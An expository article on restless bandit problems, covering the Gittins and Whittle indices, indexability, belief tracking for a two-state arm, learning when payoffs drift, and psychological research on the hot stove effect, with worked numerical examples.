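# Restless bandit problems: explore-exploit choice when payoffs drift

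## What makes a bandit problem restless

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options, called arms, whose payoffs the chooser only partly knows. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with different odds and pulls one lever at a time. Each pull gives the gambler money and information about that machine, but the machine likely to pay most now is often not the one the gambler knows least about. The gambler exploits by choosing the arm with the best record so far, and explores by choosing another to find out what it pays. In a restless bandit problem, each machine's odds also keep changing while nobody is playing it.

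The first bandit problem came from clinical trials. In the 1930s, William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that fewer of them would get the worse one (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). Herbert Robbins showed in 1952 that, with two arms, some sampling rules do as well per trial in the long run as someone who knew the better arm from the start. An exact rule for which arm to choose next was harder to find. *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) retells Peter Whittle's story of a well-known mathematician who, on hearing of a solution, answered that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

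### The Gittins index and its assumption

John Gittins and a colleague, Jones, had solved it in work they presented in 1972. Their result covers a chooser who uses exactly one arm per period and knows each arm's current state (the condition that fixes its payoff or payoff odds) and its rules of change. The chooser also discounts the future, so a payoff t periods away counts for β^t of its face value, where β lies between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, each arm has a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends on that arm alone. Using the arm with the highest current index in every period maximizes the expected discounted total payoff.

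A stopping rule determines when to stop working an arm, and it may depend on what has happened so far. For each rule, we can divide the expected discounted payoff up to the stopping time by the expected discounted number of periods. The arm's index is the highest ratio any stopping rule can reach. Weber also gives an equivalent definition, which compares the arm with a safe option that has a known, constant payoff. The index is the safe payoff at which the chooser would be indifferent between starting on the safe option and starting on the arm with the right to switch to the safe option later.

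In one of Weber's examples, a long job takes five periods and pays 9 in the last, while a short job takes two periods and pays 6 in the second. With β = 0.9, the short job has an index of 5.4/1.9, or about 2.84, and the long job has an index of about 1.44, so the short job should go first. This order gives a total discounted payoff of 10.18, compared with 9.09 for the reverse order.

The calculation assumes that the long job does not change while it waits. Suppose instead that its prize shrinks by 2 points for every period it sits idle. Doing the short job first now leaves a prize of 5 instead of 9, and the discounted total falls to 8.06. Doing the long job first still yields 9.09, so it is now the better order. The two Gittins indices do not change, because the formula counts only periods of work on an arm and ignores what happens while the arm is idle.

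The key assumption of the classical theory is that an arm's state doesn't change while it is unchosen. Leaving an arm therefore only delays its rewards, so the chooser can value each arm separately. Liu and Zhao (2008) note in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* that the work of finding the best policy for N arms grows exponentially with N if the arms are treated jointly, but only in proportion to N if each has its own index.

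### What Whittle changed

In 1988 Whittle dropped the assumption that an arm stays in the same state when it isn't used. In his model each arm has two sets of transition probabilities, one for periods in which the chooser uses it and one for periods in which the chooser doesn't. The second set can be anything, and the classical problem is the special case in which an unused arm keeps its state with probability 1. Whittle also let the chooser use M of the N arms in each period, rather than only one.

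His examples show why someone might want this. Doctors choose among treatments for a disease whose virus keeps mutating. A few aircraft track a larger number of enemy submarines, which keep moving even when no aircraft is following them. A manager rotates workers from a pool, who tire on duty and recover off duty. In this last example, the arms are the workers, and their state changes in opposite directions depending on whether they are working or resting.

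Liu and Zhao point out that Gittins's guarantee no longer holds in general after either change, so using several arms at once breaks it even when the idle arms stay still. Whittle proposed a replacement ranking rule, now called the Whittle index, which assigns a reward for leaving an arm idle. The problem gets its name from the movement of idle arms. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) call a project restless when its state evolves whether or not it receives effort.

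### Change, neglect and ignorance

An arm is restless if its state can change while it is not being played. Payoffs that vary over time are not enough, because they may change only when the arm is played.

A mine is not restless by this test, however much its yield varies. Each day's digging removes ore and may expose a new seam, so tomorrow's yield differs from today's, but a mine that closes for a year has the same ore when it reopens. The Gittins index applies because the mine changes only when it is worked.

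An arm's payoff can also be fixed but unknown, as with a treatment whose success rate nobody has measured. The doctor's estimate of that rate changes only when a patient takes the treatment. If the doctor begins by regarding every success rate as equally likely and then sees three failures, the estimated chance that the next patient recovers is one in five. If nobody takes the treatment for the next ten years, the estimate should still be one in five, because the rate is fixed and there is no new evidence about it. The classical theory can therefore handle learning by treating the estimate as the arm's state, which, like the state of the mine, changes only with use.

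*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) models a student who can put effort into schoolwork or take a safe alternative. Effort builds human capital, which makes later effort more rewarding, and neglect reduces it. The student also doesn't know whether he or she is the type who does well at school, which is fixed. When the student stops working, the belief about type stays the same because no new results come in, but human capital keeps falling, which makes the problem restless. Fryer and Harms prove that in this setting the best policy tries schoolwork first, if at all, and that a student who was right to give it up should never go back, because the case for returning only weakens with time.

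A well that refills is also restless, but drawing water lowers it and leaving it alone raises it. Niño-Mora describes a model of this general kind by Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, who had recommendation systems in mind, in which the payoff from choosing an option depends on how long ago the system last chose it. Time away is a reason to return to the well, while the opposite is true of the rusting skill. Knowing that an arm is restless is therefore not enough to decide whether to go back to it without also knowing which way its payoff moves when it is left alone.

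A research field that others advance is harder to classify. Weber lists research projects among the standard applications of the classical model, with a mathematician dividing time among favourite open problems. That fits if each problem stays unchanged while the mathematician works on another, but in a field with many researchers it may not. Someone else may build the instrument that makes a stalled question tractable, or may answer a promising one and leave little to find. A single researcher hardly affects the pace of the field, so the arm changes in much the same way whether he or she works on it or not. The owner of the well can work out the water level from the date of the last visit if it refills at a steady rate, but the researcher usually cannot tell from outside what state the field is in.

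### Two uses of the term

Researchers in operations research and in psychology both write about restless bandits, and they often mean rather different problems.

In operations research, which studies how to run systems such as queues, repair crews and communication networks, the chooser usually knows the rules of change and can often see the states as well. A maintenance manager, for example, knows how fast the machines wear and can see which of them are down. The difficulty is in planning, because the number of combinations grows so quickly that ten arms with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Most of Niño-Mora's review covers models with known rules. In some of these the states are hidden, as when a radio user must pick a channel without knowing which ones are free. In another line of work the rules are unknown too, and researchers design algorithms that learn them along the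 way.

In psychologists' experiments, participants see payoffs and have to infer from them that something has shifted. Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, had people learn from their own results while a Markov process (a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one) changed the payoffs. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, used a six-armed task and distinguished three kinds of uncertainty: risk, because an arm with known odds can still pay badly on a given try; estimation uncertainty, because the player does not know the odds; and what they call unexpected uncertainty, because the odds sometimes jump. After a bad result, a player may have been unlucky, may have overrated the arm all along, or may be facing an arm that has changed, and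 cannot tell which from the payoff alone.

This difference matters when applying results from one literature to the other. A theorem about the best policy under known rules does not describe how well a participant could have done while learning those rules during the experiment, so a participant who falls short of that policy has not necessarily reasoned badly.

### A two-state arm

A much simpler arm isolates the effect of drift. Its payoff is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Each period it switches states with probability q = 0.1, whether or not anyone chooses it, so a good or bad spell lasts ten periods on average. The chooser knows these rules but sees the arm's payoff only on choosing it. Because each state's payoff is fixed, the chooser can be uncertain only about which state the arm is in now.

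Engineers know this as the Gilbert–Elliott channel, and Liu and Zhao analyse a more general form in which the two directions of switching can have different probabilities. Their method is to track the belief, the probability that the chooser gives to the arm's being in its good state. If the chooser has just used the arm and seen it pay, the belief for the next period is 1 − q, or 0.9. If it has just failed, the belief for the next period is q, or 0.1. If the chooser leaves it alone, the belief x still has to change, because the arm may have switched unseen. It was good and stayed good, or it was bad and turned good:

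new belief = x(1 − q) + (1 − x)q

Subtract ½ from both sides and the right-hand side becomes (1 − 2q)(x − ½). So in each period without a look, the distance between the belief and ½ shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q, which is 0.8 here. At the moment of a failure the chooser knows that the arm is bad, so the belief starts at 0, a distance of ½ below the middle. After n periods it stands at

x(n) = ½(1 − (1 − 2q)^n)

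After a success the belief starts at 1 and falls by the same steps, to 1 − x(n).

| Periods since the last look | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The last column, (1 − 2q)^n, measures how much an old result still matters, and it halves about every three periods. A failure seen one period ago is strong evidence against the arm, but a success or failure seen twenty periods ago is almost no evidence.

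The rise from 0.10 towards 0.5 reflects the chooser's gradual return to the uncertainty that preceded the failure. The failure becomes less informative as time passes, even though the chooser has learned nothing new about the arm. A chooser who keeps treating the failure as recent never tries the arm again, and so never finds out that it has recovered. This is the mechanism behind the hot stove effect, a learned bias against variable options.

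With the two-state arm, only the latest observation counts, because it reveals the state. Three failures in a row therefore leave the belief at 0.10 for the next period, the same as one failure does. In the earlier example of the untested treatment and its three failures, by contrast, every result counted equally, however old.

How fast evidence should fade depends on q. At q = 0 the arm never switches, so x(n) = 0 for every n and one failure rules the arm out permanently. At q = 0.01 a result loses half its weight in about 34 periods. At q = 0.5 the arm is in effect re-drawn every period, so a failure gives no information about even the next period. Above 0.5 the arm tends to alternate, so a failure is a favourable sign for the next period. With q = 0.9, for example, the belief goes from 0 to 0.90, then 0.18, then 0.76, alternating above and below ½ as it approaches that value.

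The limit of 0.5 comes from the assumption that a good arm is as likely to go bad as a bad arm is to turn good. In Liu and Zhao's general version, the belief settles at the share of time the arm spends in its good state. If a bad arm turns good with probability 0.02 per period and a good one goes bad with probability 0.10, that share is 0.02/0.12, or one in six. After a failure on such an arm, the belief that it is good still rises as the chooser waits, but never above 0.17.

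## The Whittle index: pricing an option that changes while unused

A chooser needs more than a belief about an arm's current state to decide whether to use it, because using the arm also reveals its state, and a chooser who finds it good can keep using it. If the chooser can use only a limited number of arms at once, the decision to use one also depends on the condition of all the others. Instead of solving this joint problem, Whittle's method computes one number for each arm.

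### From a quota to a price

In Whittle's problem, a chooser must use exactly M of N arms in every period and wants the highest long-run average payoff. Whittle first weakened this quota so that the number of arms in use has to equal M only on average over time. A manager with three repair crews could then send out five today and one tomorrow. Every schedule that meets the strict quota also meets the weaker one, so the best payoff under the weaker quota is an upper bound on what the chooser can earn under the strict one.

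The next step uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that removes a constraint and puts a price on whatever it limited. If M arms are in use on average, N − M are idle on average. Let a be 1 for an arm in use and 0 for an idle one, let r be the arm's payoff, and let λ be the multiplier. The chooser now maximizes the long-run average of

Σr + λ(Σ(1 − a) − (N − M))

where the sums run over the arms. The term λ(N − M) is a constant, so it has no effect on the choice. What remains is a separate term for each arm, r + λ(1 − a), and the chooser can therefore solve N small problems instead of one enormous one. In each small problem, the arm pays as usual when the chooser uses it and pays λ when the chooser leaves it alone. This is why Whittle called λ a subsidy for passivity. If the subsidy is too low, the N separate solutions use more than M arms on average, and if it is too high they use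 fewer.

The Whittle index of an arm in a given state is the passivity subsidy at which using the arm and leaving it alone are equally good. The higher the index, the larger the subsidy needed to make the chooser leave the arm alone. Under the weaker quota, the best policy uses the arms whose index is above the subsidy that brings average use to M. For the strict quota, Whittle proposed using the M arms with the highest indices in each period. This is a rule of thumb and lacks the guarantee that holds under the weaker quota.

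When unused arms don't change state and the chooser discounts the future, the Whittle index is the same as the Gittins index. If taking the subsidy λ is best today, it will be best on every later day, because the unused arm stays in the same state. The single-arm problem is then to choose when to stop using the arm and take λ forever. The Gittins index, defined by comparing an arm with a safe option, is the value of λ at which the chooser is indifferent between starting the arm and taking λ from the outset. This argument fails for a restless arm, because the arm may improve while the chooser collects the subsidy, and the chooser may then want to return to it.

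### When an arm has an index

The definition assumes that each state has a single subsidy at which the better action switches. Whittle called an arm indexable if raising the subsidy only ever adds states in which the chooser should leave the arm alone. This condition can fail, even though a larger subsidy for idleness would seem to make idleness more attractive.

Suppose a boiler is due for service. Servicing it takes the engineer a day, costs 1 in parts and is followed by two days off. Skipping the service gives the engineer that day off, but the boiler then breaks down and needs two days of repairs that are too urgent to put off. Either way, it is due for service again on the fourth day. If the engineer receives a subsidy of λ for each day away from the boiler, servicing it yields 2λ − 1 over the three days and skipping the service yields λ. The engineer should therefore skip the service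 at a subsidy of 0.5 but do it at a subsidy of 2, when the extra paid day off is worth more than the parts. Raising the subsidy for rest has made work the better choice. At an enormous subsidy, skipping would be best again because even neglecting the repairs would pay, so the state "due for service" has no single index.

The engineer's total time off still rises with the subsidy in this example, from one day in three to two days in three. Liu and Zhao prove that, for any restless arm, total idle time never falls as the subsidy rises. Indexability is stronger because it concerns each state separately.

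The two-state arm is indexable. For a subsidy between 0 and 1, Liu and Zhao compare the value of using the arm, which is linear in the belief that the arm is good, with the value of leaving it alone, which is convex in that belief. Leaving the arm alone is better when it is certainly bad, and using it is better when it is certainly good, so the line and the curve cross exactly once. The best policy therefore uses the arm whenever the belief is above some threshold. Liu and Zhao then show that this threshold rises with the subsidy, as indexability requires.

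### How long to wait after a failure

Suppose the chooser has the two-state arm with q = 0.1 and a safe option that pays s = 0.4. The chooser collects s in every period away from the risky arm, so s acts as a passivity subsidy. After a success, the chooser should play the risky arm again. After a failure, the belief that the arm is good recovers with time, so a threshold on the belief is equivalent to a waiting time. The chooser takes the safe option for k periods and then tries the risky arm again.

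Counting from just after a failure, the chooser first collects s for k periods. The retry comes k + 1 periods after the failure and succeeds with probability x(k + 1), the belief by then. A success starts a run that lasts 1/q = 10 periods on average and ends in a failure, while an unsuccessful retry is itself the failure that ends the cycle. Each cycle therefore contains k safe periods, one failure and, on average, x(k + 1)/q successes. Dividing the cycle's expected payoff by its expected length gives the long-run average:

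(ks + x(k + 1)/q) / (k + 1 + x(k + 1)/q)

| Waiting time k | Belief at the retry | Average payoff when s = 0.4 | Whittle index at the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.579 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.596 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.597 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.593 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.572 | 0.71 |
| never retried | approaches 0.50 | 0.400 | approaches 0.83 |

The best wait before a retry is three periods. The chance of success is then 0.30, so the retry itself yields less on average than the safe 0.4. It is still worthwhile because after a success the chooser can stay with the option and receive 1 per period for ten periods on average. A chooser who considers only the next payoff waits seven periods, until the chance of success passes 0.4, and obtains 0.572. Never retrying causes by far the largest loss.

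Waiting can be worthwhile because a failed retry earns nothing and a short wait improves the chance of success. Under the best rule the chooser earns an average of about 0.60 per period, so each additional period on the safe option earns about 0.20 less than that average. Waiting a third period raises the chance of success by 0.051. Success brings ten periods, each worth 0.40 more than the average, so the expected gain is 0.21, just enough to justify the wait. A fourth period raises the chance by only 0.041, and the expected gain of 0.16 is too small to justify waiting again.

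The index comes from the same formula. At the moment when the chooser has waited k periods, using the arm now means a waiting time of k, and leaving it for one more period means k + 1. The index is the value of s at which the two give the same average. For k = 0 and k = 1, the equation is

1/2 = (s + 1.8)/3.8

which gives s = 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.24, 0.37 and 0.48 for two, three and four periods after a failure, in agreement with Liu and Zhao's general formula. These values also give the best waiting time for any other safe payoff, since the chooser should go back as soon as the index exceeds s. With s = 0.4, that happens four periods after the failure, when the index passes from 0.37 to 0.48.

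One period after a failure, the index equals the belief. If the safe payoff is only 0.10, the chooser will want to use the risky arm next period whatever happens now, because the belief can never start a period below 0.10. Trying the arm now would not change any later decision, so only the immediate payoff counts. Later, the index exceeds the belief by the value of what the chooser might find out, and this difference becomes large. An arm that has been idle for a very long time has a belief of 0.5 and an index of 0.83, so the chooser should abandon it for good only if the safe payoff exceeds 0.83. With a safe payoff of 0.7, waiting seven periods after each failure yields an average of 0.745, although the risky arm is good only half the time.

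The same numbers show how the subsidy works as a price. Suppose the chooser has 100 of these arms and no safe option. At any subsidy between 0.37 and 0.48, the best policy for each arm is to wait three periods after a failure, which puts the arm in use 57% of the time, so a subsidy in that range suits a quota of about 57 arms. The weaker quota gives an upper bound of around 42 successes in a typical period, compared with 28 if the chooser picked 57 arms at random.

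When the arms are all alike, the chooser can rank them by belief without calculating the index, because the index rises with the belief. Liu and Zhao describe this policy as a queue in which arms that have just produced a reward stay at the front and arms that have just failed go to the back. The chooser needs to know only that good arms tend to stay good, not the value of q. The index matters more when the arms differ. In Liu and Zhao's simulation of seven non-identical channels, the index policy came close to the optimum, while a policy of taking the best immediate reward did much worse.

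### Why a rule of thumb is necessary

In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved that the general restless bandit problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method solves them in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

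The result holds even if every transition is deterministic. The chooser could then work out in advance what each arm would do under any schedule, so the difficulty must come from fitting the arms' schedules together under the quota, not from chance. Some cases are still easy, such as the two-state arm with its safe option.

Whittle conjectured that the index policy would make up for this when there are many arms. If N and M grow in a fixed ratio, the payoff per arm should approach the upper bound from the weaker quota. With a very large number of arms, random fluctuations average out, and the share of arms in each state follows a differential equation. Weber and Weiss proved the conjecture in *On an index policy for restless bandits* for indexable arms, provided that this equation has a globally stable equilibrium, so that the shares settle at the same values whatever the starting mix.

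Their counterexample shows that the index policy can otherwise fall short. In the figures Weber gives, each arm has four states, and the chooser must use 83.5% of the arms at all times. An arm in use pays 10 in states 1, 2 and 3 and nothing in state 4. An idle arm pays 10 in states 3 and 4. At equilibrium, 83.6% of the arms are in the first three states, so the chooser can fill the quota without using any arms in state 4, and every arm earns 10. But the equilibrium is unstable, and under the index policy the shares keep moving around it. When less than 83.5% of the arms are in the first three states, the chooser has to use some in state 4. The average payoff is therefore 9.9993 instead of 10.

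That is a loss of less than one part in ten thousand, and Weber and Weiss found such cases extremely rare in their numerical work. The counterexample disproves the conjecture but gives little reason to distrust the index in practice. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns very large numbers of arms. For someone choosing among five or ten, the case for the index rests on simulations and on separate proofs for special cases.

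### Proving indexability, or doing without it

In 1988 Whittle wanted "simple sufficient conditions for indexability" but knew of none, as Niño-Mora recalls in the 2023 review. Most proofs since then, like Liu and Zhao's, first show that a threshold policy is best at every subsidy, then that the threshold moves in only one direction as the subsidy rises. Both steps usually need an argument specific to the model.

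Niño-Mora (2026), in *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces*, offers a more general test for arms whose state is a single number, such as a belief. The test divides the extra payoff from using the arm now, rather than leaving it alone, by the extra use of the arm that this entails. Under two technical conditions, an arm is indexable with a threshold policy exactly when this ratio never falls and never jumps as the state rises, and the ratio is then the Whittle index. The test works for long-run averages and reproduces the known index for the two-state arm. For Kalman-filter arms, which represent moving targets whose positions become more uncertain while no sensor is tracking them, the proof still depends on conjectures about certain exceptional states.

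A small change to the two-state arm makes indexability hard to prove. In *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026), a success proves that the arm is good, but a good arm also fails some of the time. Suppose it pays in only half of its good periods, and q is still 0.1. After a success the belief is 0.90, as before. One failure now lowers it to 0.75 instead of 0.10, and three in a row lower it to 0.43. Earlier proofs of indexability for this kind of arm needed severe restrictions, such as heavy discounting of the future. Niño-Mora proves that the conditions for indexability hold for part of the range of thresholds and finds no violation in numerical tests of the rest. The resulting index policy usually beat the alternatives, often by a wide margin. But it could fall well short of the upper bound, and tests with two types of arm gave no sign that the shortfall disappears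 as the number of arms grows.

With three or more hidden states, a belief is a list of probabilities, and such lists have no obvious order in which to place a threshold. Liu and Jia (2026), in *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability*, approximate the index by looking a fixed number of periods, t, ahead. Their method does not assume indexability but checks for it numerically, and all 2,715 of their three-state test cases passed. If the arm is indexable, the error shrinks in proportion to β^t, where β is the discount factor. In the tests, 95% of the errors were below 0.022 with one period of lookahead and below 0.001 with eight, measured against a fifteen-period calculation.

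Narasimha and Gast (2025), in *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, drop the index altogether. Their policy plans a few periods ahead using the weaker, average form of the quota, carries out only the first period of the plan, and then plans again from the new states. It needs neither indexability nor Weber and Weiss's stability condition, and every arm may be different. Under a condition on how the arms mix over time, its shortfall per arm is at most of order 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of arms halves the bound. In simulations, plans of only five periods did better than the leading alternative, including on problems that other researchers had designed to make priority rules perform badly. The policy must solve a new optimization problem every period, whereas a chooser can calculate a table of indices once and reuse it.

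### When the drift is unknown

All of these methods assume that the rules of change are known. The three-period waiting time, for instance, depends on knowing that q is 0.1. In *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, Slivkins and Upfal (2008) study a chooser who must track drifting arms without knowing their payoff distributions. Each of the k arms (k no longer means a waiting time) has an expected payoff between 0 and 1 that takes a small random step of typical size σ every period. They measure the chooser's loss relative to always using the arm that is best at that moment.

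If payoffs did not drift, a good learning rule would bring the average loss per period down to zero, because the chooser would eventually identify the best arm. With drifting payoffs, Slivkins and Upfal prove that no rule can get it below the order of kσ². The two best arms are within σ/4 of each other in a share of periods of order kσ. When they are this close, either may be clearly ahead after the next step, and the chooser cannot tell which from past experience because the step has only just happened. Choosing the wrong arm loses an amount of order σ, and multiplying that loss by the share of periods gives kσ².

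The two-state arm has a permanent loss of the same kind, even though the chooser knows q. Someone who could always see the arm's state would use it when it was good and take the safe 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. The best waiting rule averages 0.597.

Slivkins and Upfal also give a rule that comes close to their lower limit when the chooser can see the current expected payoff of the arm in use. The chooser uses the current leader at least every other period. An arm last seen t periods ago has probably moved by no more than about σ√t, so the chooser leaves it alone until it could have drifted level with the leader. The wait therefore grows with the square of the gap. With σ = 0.01, and ignoring a slowly varying factor, an arm that was 0.1 behind is due for another look after about 100 periods, and one that was 0.2 behind after about 400. A simpler policy, which tests every arm, uses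 the best for a fixed time and then starts again, does worse because its loss grows in proportion to σ instead of σ².

Usually the chooser sees only the payoff, which mixes the arm's quality with luck. Slivkins and Upfal's guarantee for this case is weaker, with a loss of order kσ, ignoring logarithmic factors. At σ = 0.01, that is a hundred times kσ². They could not establish how much of the difference a better rule would remove.

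## The hot stove effect and how people choose when payoffs drift

The waiting rules and index policies above mostly suit a chooser who knows how the arms change. People choosing between a risky option and a safe one often know only the results they got from the options they tried. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that this limited information alone can make someone look averse to risk.

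### Why underestimates last

Their argument starts from a learner who repeats what has gone well and drops what has gone badly, and it doesn't assume that the learner dislikes risk. Early results are partly luck, so the learner overrates some options and underrates others. Overrated options keep getting chosen, and further results bring their estimates down towards the truth, but the learner stops choosing underrated options, so their estimates stay too low. This biases the learner against new options and, most of all, against variable ones, whose early results are the most misleading. The effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one.

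Suppose a risky option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance and a safe option pays 0, so the two have the same average payoff. Each learner starts on the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one once their running total is negative. Half of the learners lose on the first trial and switch. The rest have +1, so none of them switch on the second trial, but half of them fall back to 0. Half of those at 0 then lose on the third trial and switch, which leaves 3/8 of all learners on the risky option. About 25% are still on it after 10 trials and about 8% after 100.

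An observer at trial 100 would see 92% of people on the safe option and might conclude that they dislike risk. Switching has not lowered the group's average payoff, because everyone who left the risky option is 1 point down and the remaining 8% are ahead by an average of about 11.6 points. Switching does lower the average when the risky option is better. If that option pays +1 with probability 0.6, it yields an average of 0.2 points per trial more than the safe option, yet two-thirds of learners will eventually abandon it.

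Few people abandon an option after a bad start, but Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the negative bias remains even if a bad impression only reduces the number of further tries. In one example, payoffs vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, the ten extra tries shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, while the single extra try shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative one. This bias arises even though every learner calculates the average correctly, because the early results determine how much more evidence they collect.

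Learners who update by Bayes' rule take the sample size into account, and Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average. Most can still end up too pessimistic. With normally distributed payoffs and priors, more than half finish with estimates below the prior average if a better first impression leads to more sampling. Learners with a poor first impression collect little evidence, so their estimates tend to stay low, while some with a good first impression collect enough to discover that they were lucky and lower their estimates.

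If missing evidence causes the bias, showing people what the unchosen option would have paid (the forgone payoff) should reduce it. This information should matter a great deal when the risky option's high payoff is rare, because early results then often make the option look worse than it is. If the high payoff has a probability of 0.1, 59% of people who try the risky option five times will never see it. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* reports a stronger hot stove effect than earlier research had suggested, in experiments where people had to learn about gambles by sampling them.

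Denrell and March point out that slower learning, less precise learning and unreliable memory all reduce the bias, because a learner who reacts less to bad results gives an option more chances. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

### Recency without risk aversion

If payoffs drift, a learner who abandons an option after a loss may also miss its later recovery. Biele and colleagues tested whether people come to avoid a risky option whose payoffs drift. Wright and Rakow (2023) describe the task in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*. The risky option paid +1 in its good state and −1 in its bad state, while the safe option always paid 0. In the first of two experiments, a good state continued into the next trial with probability 0.95 or 0.50.

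A second probability, either 0.05 or 0.50, governed what followed a bad state. Wright and Rakow describe it as the chance that a bad state continued, but it was more likely the chance that a bad state turned good. If their description were right, an option with the values 0.95 and 0.05 would be good on 95% of trials regardless of its previous state, so participants would have had nothing to track. If the second probability was instead the chance of turning good, the same option's good and bad spells would each last 20 trials on average, and the risky option would be worth the same as the safe one in the long run.

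The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants responded to the transition probabilities, and Wright and Rakow describe the participants' performance as near-optimal. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, a pattern called positive recency. They were also more likely to choose the risky option just after losing on it than just after choosing the safe option, a pattern Biele and colleagues call inertia.

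Recency and risk neutrality are a puzzling combination, because a learner who gives great weight to the latest result should suffer a strong hot stove effect. The learning model in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* shows why. After each choice, the learner moves the estimate for the chosen option a fraction α of the way towards the payoff just received and leaves the other option's estimate unchanged. The learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate.

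Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the learner loses 1 point on the risky option. With α = 0.2, its estimate falls to −0.2. If choices follow the estimates moderately closely (β = 3), the chance of choosing the risky option on the next trial is 35%. With α = 0.8, the estimate falls to −0.8 and the chance is 8%. These chances stay the same until the learner tries the risky option again, which takes about 3 trials on average with α = 0.2 and 12 with α = 0.8.

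But recency does not lead to risk aversion if people return to the risky option often enough. Someone facing the fixed even odds of the earlier example might repeat the risky choice after 90% of wins and 50% of losses, and switch to the risky option after 30% of safe choices. This person shows both recency and inertia. On average, they leave the risky option after 30% of risky choices, the same rate at which they return to it, so each option gets half the trials. If they returned after only 10% of safe choices, the risky option would get a quarter of the trials, even though they reacted to wins and losses exactly as before.

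These habits earn nothing extra when the odds are fixed, but they raise earnings when the option drifts. If good and bad spells last 20 trials on average, the same person chooses the risky option on 71% of trials in good spells and 40% in bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.16 points per trial. Someone who knew the rules and waited six trials after each loss would earn about 0.35 points per trial.

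### The contingent sampler

Biele and colleagues explain their results with a model they call a contingent sampler, in which a person recalls a few past experiences from similar situations and chooses the option that did best in them. Hochman and Erev (2013) later studied a related learning problem in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*. They got the best fit by treating two situations as similar when the last four outcomes were the same.

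A simpler version, in which the person recalls three experiences at a time, shows how this works when spells last 20 trials on average. Just after a win, the person recalls other occasions just after a win. The risky option paid again on 95% of these, so the three memories nearly always favour it. Just after a loss, the person recalls occasions when the risky option had just lost. It lost again on 95% of these, so the person moves to the safe option. These responses to wins and losses produce positive recency.

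After six trials on the safe option, the person's last loss is no longer recent, so the relevant memories are now of earlier returns after a similar absence. About 26% of such returns succeed, so wins will outnumber losses in about one in six samples of three memories. If they don't, the person stays on the safe option and recalls a new sample on the next trial. Before long, one of these samples will favour going back.

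In the simple learning model, a loss lowers a single estimate of the option's value, which stays low for as long as the person avoids the option. The contingent sampler has no such estimate, so a loss affects choices only in situations like the one where it happened, and an unlucky sample affects only one choice. The person can therefore react strongly to the latest result without avoiding the option for long.

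The model also explains how people can respond to the transition probabilities without calculating them. If both probabilities are 0.50, the risky option wins half the time after a win and half the time after a loss. Three memories from either situation favour it half the time, so the person chooses it on about half of all trials, whatever the latest result.

Inertia is harder to explain. When spells are long, the trial just after a loss is the worst time to choose the risky option, so memories of similar occasions should discourage it. A smaller hot stove effect within the model may explain part of the inertia. Someone who has switched back from the safe option to the risky one only once or twice, and lost each time, has only bad memories of switching back and could stay on the safe option for a long time. This lowers the overall rate of risky choices after safe ones. Pooling people with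 different tastes would have a similar effect, because most of the losses come from people who like the risky option and most of the safe choices from people who avoid it.

Forgetting could also bring people back to an option they had left. In the memory model from *Instance-based Learning* (Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez, 2010), an option's value is a weighted average of its remembered payoffs, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose someone won 1 point on the risky option two trials ago and lost 1 point on the last trial. With the paper's parameters, fitted to 60 choice problems, and ignoring random noise and starting expectations, the loss gets 84% of the weight and the option's value is −0.67. After twenty more trials on the safe option, the loss is 21 trials old and the win is 22, so they count almost equally and the value has risen to −0.05. Putting much more weight on recent payoffs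 makes the person leave quickly after a loss, but it also makes that loss matter less after a long absence.

### Averages and individuals

People can differ widely even when their average choice is risk-neutral. If half the participants settled on the risky option and half on the safe one, the average would be the same as if everyone split their choices equally. Biele and colleagues' finding describes the typical participant, so a minority may still have learned to avoid the risky option. Large individual differences are common in such tasks. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, found that people varied substantially in how well they did and how often they switched, both when payoffs changed suddenly and when they changed gradually.

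We also can't tell from the average whether the hot stove mechanism was absent or something else offset it. A person may underrate the risky option after a loss but return to it out of curiosity, or because options in this task often recover. A better test is to give everyone the same drifting problem but show only some people the payoffs of the options they didn't choose.

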